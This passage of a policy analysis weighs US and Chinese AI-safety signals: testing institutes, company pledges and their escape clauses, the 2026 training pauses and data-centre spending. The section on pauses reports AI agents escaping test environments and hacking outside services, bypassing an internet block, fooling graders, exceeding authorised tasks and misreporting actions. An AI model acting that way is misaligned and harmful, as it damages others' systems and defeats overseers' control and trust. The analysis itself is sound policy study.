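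The competitive work may have helped the centre survive. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cited the DeepSeek evaluation in a June letter that called the capacity to evaluate frontier AI increasingly critical. If politicians support the centre because it helps the United States compete, its budget may last longer, but Beijing has less reason to see that budget as money spent on restraint.

### What Beijing can no longer see

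The centre lost influence in 2026 but kept its formal mandate. In April the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher who had started days earlier, to resign. His successor left after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also run the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

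In June, shortly after Trump signed his order on early government access to models, officials told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House also made it take down a notice about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre kept testing models internally.

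Despite the halt, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, and the incident practices followed in October. Officials have not explained publicly why they allowed the July release. If they publish tests of Chinese models and keep tests of American ones private, Beijing learns what Washington thinks of Chinese safeguards but not how strictly it treats American companies.

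These changes may weaken oversight in some ways and strengthen it in others. Security agencies want a larger role in testing, and companies worry that officials might judge a model risky and slow its release. The government could end up holding back more models than before, based on tests that foreigners cannot see. The United States could then exercise more restraint while China believed it was exercising less. Some observers think closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

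OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This gives a Chinese analyst no evidence that the centre slows companies down, since a company might equally want a friendly, voluntary tester instead of a regulator.

### China's network

The China AI Safety and Development Association puts development before safety in its Chinese name, which China Focus translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. Its founders include researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its members include two agencies with direct government ties, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The Carnegie Endowment has called it a "loose coalition". The association does not appear to publish a budget or a staff count,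 and research on frontier risks seems to come mainly from its members under their own names.

A network of existing institutions takes little effort to assemble, so a government intent on racing could have created one just to have something to present in Paris. The association is better evidence that prominent Chinese scientists take AI safety seriously than that the Politburo does. China Focus notes that the association's members are close to the state, which gives them more influence on policy at home but makes Western partners doubt their independence. Chinese scientists could have the same doubt about an American centre that writes guidance with the NSA.

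Chinese regulators do a great deal of testing, mainly of what public chatbots say, which a comparison of the two institutes alone would miss. For now, expertise on frontier risks and legal power over companies belong to different parts of the Chinese system. Washington would learn more if China gave the association's experts a say in whether regulators register a model than if it enlarged the association.

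In July 2026 China also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, with 29 founding states, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The new body probably takes more money and diplomatic effort than the association, but its purpose is to spread AI and increase China's influence over the rules. Analysts cited in Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* expect China to pair it with cheaper, open-weight models. A country racing to lead in AI would willingly fund such a body to win foreign customers.

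### What would make an institute a costly signal

An institute puts a racer at a disadvantage when it gives something away to the rival or takes up developers' time. Joint testing would give something away. Sheehan suggests that American and Chinese experts share ways to test whether models can design new pathogens or evade their operators. He acknowledges that knowing how to test for an ability can come close to knowing how to build it. He would still share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. A racer would be more reluctant, since it cares more about the 2%. The offer would also be a stronger signal from Washington than from Beijing today, because frontier safety research is more established in the United States and Americans would have more to give away.

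A power to stop releases would delay developers only if testers used it. In the earlier invented example, a racer lost 2 points per month of delay and gained 8 by convincing China. If the institute could hold a leading model for six months, a racer would lose 12 points with each hold. If the institute held one model in four, a racer would expect to lose only 3 points and would still create the institute. To deter a racer, the institute would have to hold more than two models in three, or more than one in three if each hold lasted a year.

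If a racer had spent less on safeguards, its models might fail more often, and the testers' power would be costlier for it. But a racer would also appoint lenient testers. Beijing would therefore take the power seriously only if the president could not overrule or dismiss the testers, and the White House has just shown how quickly it can remove the head of the American centre.

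## Company safety pledges

No safety institute in either country can order a developer to hold back a dangerous model, so much depends on what developers have promised. American and Chinese companies have made safety pledges since 2023, often at a government's request. Like a government's promise, a company's pledge constrains it only if breaking the pledge would hurt it more than keeping it. A company doesn't answer to voters, but its employees, customers, investors and regulators might punish it.

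### Who would punish a company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes asking each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had swayed them. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that recruits may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them because they want to fit in. Even if Amodei is right, he describes a reward for adopting a practice, not a penalty for dropping one.

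Anthropic's record is a rough test of the penalty for dropping a safety pledge. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Less than nine months later it raised 81.3 billion dollars in the largest stock-market listing in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Some employees or customers may have objected, but nothing they did kept investors away.

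Courts and regulators can punish some broken promises. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. These rules apply mainly to companies that break their promises in secret and are of little use against one that announces a new policy. State laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks have the same limit, since a developer can publish a looser framework.

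### Six pledges, clause by clause

None of the six main pledges contains a penalty. They differ in what triggers them, what the company must then do, how it can get out of the pledge, and who checks compliance.

| Pledge | Trigger | Action promised | Way out | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Release of a model more powerful than those of the time | Test it, protect its weights, report its limits | Ends when similar regulation takes effect | Some testing by outside experts |
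| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risk above a threshold the company sets, which safeguards cannot lower | Do not develop or release the model | The company can revise its thresholds | Published frameworks |
| Chinese industry pledge, December 2024 | None | Test models, set up safety teams, protect data, be more open | None needed | Mainly the companies' own disclosures |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" capability | Put safeguards in place before release, and for "Critical" during development too | OpenAI may change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Internal advisers, who may call in outsiders |
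| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, February 2026 | Serious risk of catastrophe while Anthropic has a significant lead | Delay development | Anthropic lacks a significant lead | Published risk reports, with outside review of some |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None; covers all training and deployment | Monitor models, audit the controls, fix problems | None needed | An auditor the company chooses |

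The Seoul commitments have the strongest wording, because the sixteen signatories promised not to develop a model if they could not make it safe enough. But each company sets its own risk threshold, so a company that plans to race can set one so high that it never expects to reach it. Amodei makes an even looser promise in his latest essay. He believes that AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but nobody outside the company could tell when that condition had been met.

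Zhipu AI, the Beijing company now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory at Seoul. Signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, but Zhipu did not. Without published thresholds, American analysts could not tell whether any later release broke the pledge.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a safety pledge through an industry alliance in December 2024. They promised more openness but did not say when they would halt development or deployment. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year. Concordia's ten are not the same group as the signatories, so the figure does not directly measure broken promises, but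 it does suggest that openness remains optional.

### Promises that lapse when a rival catches up

Because of their escape clauses, OpenAI's and Anthropic's pledges require the least sacrifice when restraint would matter most. Suppose a company promises to hold back a dangerous model for six months while it builds safeguards, unless a competitor catches up sooner. In the earlier invented example, a racer lost 2 points for each month of delay and stood to gain 8, so without an escape clause it would not promise a six-month delay, which would lose it 12. With the clause, it would lose only 2 points if the competitor were one month behind and 6 if the competitor were three months behind, so it would make the promise in either case. The promise would distinguish a racer from a more restrained company only if the competitor were more than four months behind.

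Companies nearly level with their rivals have the least time to make a model safe before someone else releases one, and their promises would also lapse soonest.

The companies have a serious reason for the clauses. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that if a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models, and others would build the dangerous model anyway. OpenAI's clause rests on similar reasoning, since its own safeguards reduce the total risk less once a rival has released a dangerous system without any. Amodei goes further and calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. On this view, a company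 that promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did would be putting its own freedom from blame ahead of the world's safety.

This argument is strongest if rivals would ignore a pause. But Amodei also argues that rivals copy good practices, and that a leading company has more influence on them. If that is true of testing and security, it could also be true of a pause, and a company that stopped might slow its competitors instead of just losing to them. He could reply that copying a test is a much smaller sacrifice for a competitor than copying a pause. Every developer can also see itself as the careful one, and if they all do, each has a reason to keep going.

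A company that wants restraint and one that wants to race would both write an escape clause that ends a safety pledge if a rival keeps racing, so the clause can't be used to tell them apart. Each company also judges for itself whether the condition is met.

Some conditions in company safety pledges are easier to check than others. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would loosen its requirements only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would publicly acknowledge doing so. A rival could see that acknowledgment. Anthropic's condition depends on how far ahead the company thinks it is, which outsiders can only estimate.

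The choice of condition also affects what two careful companies would do. If each may drop its safeguards only when the other releases something dangerous, both can keep them indefinitely. If each may proceed once it has lost its lead, both may proceed when they draw level, even if neither has been reckless. Anthropic also promised in version 3 to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, which limits this problem only if those efforts are good.

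Anthropic's earlier pledge was not quite unconditional either. From October 2024, a footnote in the policy let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, but the company would then have had to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2026 change was therefore smaller than it looked, though it made the exception part of the main promise.

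A promise that holds only while an American company is ahead looks to Beijing like an offer to be careful as long as China stays behind. The company's restraint would end if a Chinese developer caught up, even if that developer had been careful too. Such a promise gives China no reason to slow down, because slowing down would preserve the American lead that worries it.

### The White House accord of September 2026

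On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, although both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

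Each signatory agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check that its controls work, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a clause requiring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Other governments have an interest in that clause because an escaped agent could break into their systems too.

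Compared with the 2023 commitments, the accord gives outsiders a larger role and covers training as well as release. But the companies promised only to fix problems, and the accord omits the most important step, a promise to stop training if they can't. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, or an honest one whose reports only its board would read. The text allows the steps to be made law later.

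Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* also quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His signature shows Beijing that he supports such controls, but not that he would accept a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Like a testing institute, such controls require little sacrifice and would also suit a government set on racing.

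### Amodei's essay and the replies

The accord came 17 days after Amodei had asked for more. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, supplied the phrase that he used for his goal in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of badly behaved agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He did not propose a halt. He wanted developers to leave enough time to make each model safe, in three steps:

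1. Every frontier developer takes in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The second step addresses the weakness of escape clauses, since companies that slow down together have no need to fear each other. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei wants an exemption. He sketched four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on using AI to make bioweapons to a full pause.

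Embedded evaluators would make it harder for a company to break a promise in secret, though they could not stop it from openly changing its policy. They could publish their findings, with some limits for confidentiality and security, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A company racing ahead would dislike that more than one showing restraint, because it would have more to hide. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by the end of November.

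American rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The rest of the plan was easy to support because no company had to slow down until the others agreed to do so.

Trump refused and said that the United States was ahead of China. The next day he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that might let China overtake America, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports. Beijing learned more about the American government from his refusal than from the executives' support, just as it would from a refusal to sign a harmless declaration.

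Beijing objected instead to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and to his call for Washington to keep its limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The quarrel was not about whether AI is dangerous. Castillo and Chan (2026) note in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that China's minister of state security called for faster work on managing AI's risks in an article published the same weekend.

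Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. That may be good policy for the United States, and it is probably the only version Washington might accept. It is a weak signal to China, however, because it promises that the sender will lose nothing. The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-sided race in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. In that model, the follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

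Critics at home also doubted his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. A company in the lead gives up a lot if it slows down alone, but it keeps its place if everyone slows down at once, so even one that cared only about profit could support a joint slowdown.

Amodei's follow-up essay on 30 November contained a more costly pledge. Besides delaying the training of its next model, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let regulators extend it.

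The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is far too short. He supposes that AI might need only six more generations to reach the dangerous level, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. In the earlier example, a racer would lose less than 1 point from each wait, compared with the 8 it might gain. The real loss would be smaller, since Anthropic can still use the model for safety research and sell access to it. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading, though the essay's good news about how much Claude had sped up Anthropic's programmers may have helped.

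Within hours, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people. Amodei does not think promises will be enough. According to UA.News, he said that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law."

### Whether a company speaks for its government

China's reaction to the essay is some evidence that Chinese observers treat American companies as part of the state. Global Times linked the essay to an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" (quoted by Alberto), even though the president had rejected the essay's main proposal. Years earlier, Chinese military writers described by Patell and Guest had similarly linked AlphaGo to American power. The Foreign Ministry's statement is weaker evidence, because a journalist had asked for it. Amodei had also asked Washington to act against China, so it was reasonable to read that part of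 the essay as advice on American policy.

Washington makes the same assumption about Chinese companies, with some legal basis, since China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, the US Commerce Department added the company to its export blacklist, saying its research helped modernise China's military. Commerce may have been right, but other Chinese developers could see that signing had not protected Zhipu, and might reasonably conclude that a safety pledge would not help them in Washington.

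Washington and Beijing would misread company pledges less if they asked what the government did about each one. A pledge the government had no part in writing shows what the company wants but hardly anything about the state. The December 2024 pledge came through an alliance with close ties to Chinese ministries, so officials probably at least approved of it, though it contained very little. Trump signed the 2026 accord himself, but it also contained very little. CSET suggests that companies and governments can make a commitment more credible by sending compatible messages. In September 2026 their messages conflicted, as the leading companies asked to slow down and the president called the idea a conspiracy.

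A company's pledge also sets its country back less than it sets back the company. Suppose the leading American developer held a model back for six months while another American developer was one month behind and had promised nothing. The United States would lose one month of progress, or 2 points in the earlier example, which a government set on racing could easily accept. The same is true in China, where several developers are close together. A pledge would slow the whole country only if every company near the frontier kept it. Beijing could order its companies to do so, but Congress would have to pass a law, or at least the antitrust exemption that Amodei wants.

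## Paused training and withheld models

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond pledges and paused parts of their training for days or weeks. Each also withheld a model it had already built. Their loss was a forgone gain, a benefit that a sender could have had but chose not to take.

### Why a racer pays more

A testing institute costs a government about the same whether or not it means to race. But the loss from giving up a benefit depends on how much the government values it, so a government that hopes for a decisive lead loses more by giving up six weeks of progress than one that would settle for parity. A rich government can fund a second institute, but it can't buy back six weeks that a rival has used to catch up.

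Pausing training or withholding a model is a real sacrifice only if the sender could have benefited from going ahead. Some of the loss may also be temporary, since a company that halts a training run can use the chips for other work. The sender can usually end the pause at any time.

### What the companies gave up

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but did not release it until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. In a 2023 report, CSET interpreted the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue by waiting.

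Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude fits that label only loosely, since the company could have ended it on any day. Still, it is the clearest case of a company holding back without an accident to prompt it, and Anthropic may have lost the head start in chatbots to OpenAI as a result. The delay did little to reassure anyone abroad at the time, because hardly anyone outside the company knew of it. Anthropic released Claude once competitors had caught up, so the delay ended much as the company's later pledge with an escape clause would.

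The cases of 2026 were shorter, but the companies disclosed more about them.

| Case | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 7 April to 9 June, when Anthropic released a version with safeguards | Public release | Use by selected partners |
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks after the July hacking incident | Some training of its newest models | Other research and products |
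| OpenAI's largest planned run | Until 28 August | The run itself | Smaller training runs |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks after the July incidents | Training in those environments | Other training |
| OpenAI's second pause | 11 days, to 1 October | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Products |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | From the planned October launch | Public release | Sales of other models |
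| Anthropic's next model | Six weeks or more, announced on 30 November | The first stage of training | Safety research and sales of existing models |

OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It held back its largest planned training run for longer, until it had new security requirements in place.

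OpenAI's second reason to slow down was its next model, Astra. On 7 August it announced that Astra might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks without human guidance. That would put the model at the "Critical" level of the company's Preparedness Framework, which required stronger safeguards before development could continue at full speed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient, and was preparing to release the model, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

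The second pause was wider and shorter. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and retested its defences, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model involved, even though its reward system had already correctly penalised the behaviour. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training resumed on 1 October.

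Three days before that, OpenAI had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. The model sometimes went beyond the tasks that users had authorised and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a different model had caused the September incident, so this decision was separate from the pause.

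OpenAI gave up less by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than the announcement might suggest, because it almost immediately released GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol came close to the existing GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the price, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. In one test Sol tried to get around warnings 23.5% of the time, against 17.4% for GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI did not hold every new model to the standard of its best-behaved one. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra too.

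Anthropic paused some training after disclosing in July that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning in its riskier environments for several weeks while it built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, though some environments still awaited review.

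The same post revealed earlier sacrifices. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool its graders. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Gizmodo notes that this began around the time the company withheld Mythos.

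Some of these sacrifices would reassure Beijing less than Washington might hope. Anthropic tightened its security partly because Mythos had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers, and a company determined to stay ahead of China would also want to protect its models from theft. Chinese organisations also had no access to Mythos, and a model that can find unknown software flaws probably worries a defence official more when only the other side has it.

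Meta also held back a model, Muse, in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company did so because of safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. A company that delays a model therefore does not necessarily support a general slowdown.

### What the pauses cost in weeks

People outside the companies cannot measure how much progress each one lost, but they can estimate it roughly by multiplying the length of each pause by the share of frontier progress that stopped. A company that halts half of its most important work for two weeks loses about one week of progress.

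The shares below and two of the lengths are guesses. OpenAI did not say when its largest run would otherwise have started, so the estimate assumes three weeks beyond the first pause. It also assumes that Anthropic's "several weeks" means three to five.

| Pause | Length in weeks | Share of progress stopped | Weeks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | 2 | 50–75% | 1.0–1.5 |
| OpenAI's largest run, after the first pause | 3 | 25–50% | 0.8–1.5 |
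| OpenAI's second pause | 1.6 | 75–100% | 1.2–1.6 |
| Anthropic's training environments | 3–5 | 25–50% | 0.8–2.5 |
| Anthropic's next model | 6 | 50–100% | 3.0–6.0 |

OpenAI's three delays total 3 to 4.6 weeks. American government testers had judged the best open Chinese model in mid-2026 to be four to six months behind American ones. If OpenAI alone had set the American pace, its delays would have cut that lead by a tenth to a quarter. The true reduction is probably smaller, because Anthropic and Google also build frontier models and could have moved ahead while OpenAI waited. Anthropic's own August pause slightly limits this effect.

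A racer could have made any of these delays and still come out ahead. In the earlier example, only a pause of more than four months would have deterred it. The racer would have lost about 2 points from delays like OpenAI's and about 3 from a six-week delay like Anthropic's, while gaining 8.

The safeguards may slow OpenAI's research more than its pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model use it monitors. If half of the company's research compute went to monitored use, monitoring would require about 10% more compute overall. If research slowed in proportion, the company would lose roughly five weeks every year, more than it lost in all its pauses. But a developer racing to build more capable AI would also want some of this monitoring, since an agent that attacks outside systems can halt a project, and OpenAI could reduce the monitoring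 at any time without outsiders noticing.

### Fear of accidents

Most of the 2026 pauses followed the companies' own accidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes Anthropic as the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. A company whose agents have just broken into other firms' computers may pause training because it fears lawsuits, new regulation, angry customers or another attack. None of these reasons depends on what China does, and a company intent on racing would share them.

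Anthropic told Axios that its pauses were meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and secure its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI tied the end of its September pause to repairs and tests. Each company stopped for about as long as the work required and then resumed training. Neither asked China for anything or offered to extend its pause if Chinese developers joined.

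For illustration, if 90% of restrainers and 80% of racers would pause after such an accident, a Chinese analyst who had thought there was a 20% chance that the sender was a restrainer should raise that estimate only to 22%. If 30% of restrainers and 5% of racers would pause for the same time without an accident, the analyst should raise it from 20% to 60%.

OpenAI disputes that it only reacted. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new measures are part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve. The slowdown of Astra partly supports this claim, because a capability test prompted it and OpenAI was following a rule it had already written. That is better evidence than an untested pledge. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the July attack, so it is hard to know whether it would have followed the rule as strictly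 without that scrutiny.

There is a serious argument that Beijing should give the pauses more weight because nobody staged them for China. In Jervis's terms, a pause after an accident is an index, since a company that stops because its own agents frighten it reveals that it fears something besides losing the race. That fear matters for a bargain because a company or government that expects faster development to cause disasters has more to gain if its rival slows down too. A goodwill pause would reveal less, because whoever announced it would have chosen its length and timing to impress.

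The argument is right about the companies' fears but overstates what they would give up. Companies that fear accidents can slow down together, or they can build better safeguards and then resume development at full speed. So far they have mainly chosen safeguards, though Anthropic also wants a joint slowdown. Its August post distinguishes safety decisions within one company from pacing across the whole field, which it thinks needs a mechanism that others can verify. By Anthropic's own account, then, its pauses are no substitute for coordinated ones.

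The pauses were also partly staged. OpenAI briefed reporters about its August measures and chose a title about "pacing". Anthropic disclosed the February rollback and the April freeze months after they happened, when both made its record look better. The rollback and freeze were genuine indices at the time, since no foreign audience was watching, but Beijing knows of them only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

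A Chinese analyst would learn more from three details of a pause than from the pause itself. The first is whether the company stayed stopped after fixing the fault, since a company that was racing would restart at once. The second is whether it permanently discarded something useful. OpenAI did this with the model in the September incident, but it has not said how much training was lost, and the model may have been a small experiment. The third is whether rivals kept advancing during the pause. Anthropic's delay of its next model looks strongest on these tests because Amodei announced it in an essay about slowing the industry, with no promise that competitors would follow. It is also the longest of the training delays, but at the start of December it had barely begun, and Anthropic could shorten it.

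OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For 22 days, anyone relying on its public statements could have thought the pause was still in force. If Beijing had slowed its own developers in response to the pause, it would have held them back for three weeks while OpenAI trained. There is no sign that Beijing did so, but the episode would give it reason to insist on prompt notice when training resumes.

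### Delays at Chinese companies

Chinese companies have delayed models too, but the best-known cases had little to do with frontier risk. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after receiving government approval. Foreign chatbots were gaining users during those more than five months. But Baidu had no choice about the delay, and the approval rules focused mainly on what a chatbot might say. An American analyst could infer that Beijing would sacrifice speed for political control, but not that it would do so to guard against runaway AI.

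DeepSeek's next major model fell behind schedule in 2025. Press reports attributed the delay to problems with training on Huawei's chips, which Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use, and to its founder's dissatisfaction with the results. If the reports are right, DeepSeek was trying to go faster and failed. Such problems would also make a deliberate delay hard to recognize.

A Chinese developer could hold back a dangerous model and get little credit for it abroad. Announcing plans in advance would help, because outsiders could compare them with what the company later did. If Alibaba finished one of the very large models it has announced, published the results of a failed control test and kept the model off the market, American officials could see that it had been able to release the model and had given something up by not doing so. Beijing could strengthen the signal by confirming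 that it had approved the decision.

### Whether governments have forgone anything

The American pauses of 2026 were company decisions. A White House official stressed to Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration about Astra "voluntarily". The government did not publicly press OpenAI to move faster, as a government willing to accept any risk for speed might have, but this is only faint evidence of restraint. Washington itself stopped a frontier model only once, with its June directive to Anthropic, which aimed to keep the model from foreigners.

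It is harder to say whether any government has ever given up a frontier AI project of its own. Washington mostly relies on private developers, so it loses little by not training a rival to their models. A government has given up a project only if it had a serious plan and the means to carry it out, and no company did the work instead. Outsiders can establish the first two conditions from budgets, contracts and hiring if the plan was public, but the cancellation of a secret plan will probably be secret too.

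The United States once gave up its biological weapons unilaterally, and the result suggests that such restraint may achieve little. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced the weapons and ended the American offensive programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States then destroyed its stocks. The loss was smaller than it looked, because the country had nuclear weapons and its officials doubted the military value of biological ones. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and secretly expanded its own programme. Some of the Soviet scientists who worked on it later said they had believed that the Americans still had a programme too.

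## Data centres, state programmes and chip controls

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training in the third quarter of 2026, but the companies that build data centres spent more than ever. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Most of the money went on data centres and their chips.

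None of the four companies was trying to tell Beijing anything, so the spending is an index in Jervis's sense. Foreign analysts can check much of it against company accounts, power contracts and satellite pictures, and a company can't easily get its money back once it has bought the chips. But the spending suggests a lack of restraint only if a country that was holding back would have built less.

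### What the United States is building

The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald notes that the upper figure fell slightly in October because Microsoft expected suppliers to deliver some capacity late, a drop that a hopeful Chinese analyst could mistake for caution.

SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, plans to invest 88.1 billion dollars this year and 278 billion in 2027 in its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. The 2027 figure exceeds what any of the other four companies plans to spend in 2026. In September, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts.

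Two programmes look more like national projects because President Trump announced them. One is Stargate, which he presented at the White House in January 2025. Under the plan, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX would spend 500 billion dollars on American data centres over four years. By September 2025 the partners had named sites with nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity. Trump promised to help with permits, but the federal government did not invest.

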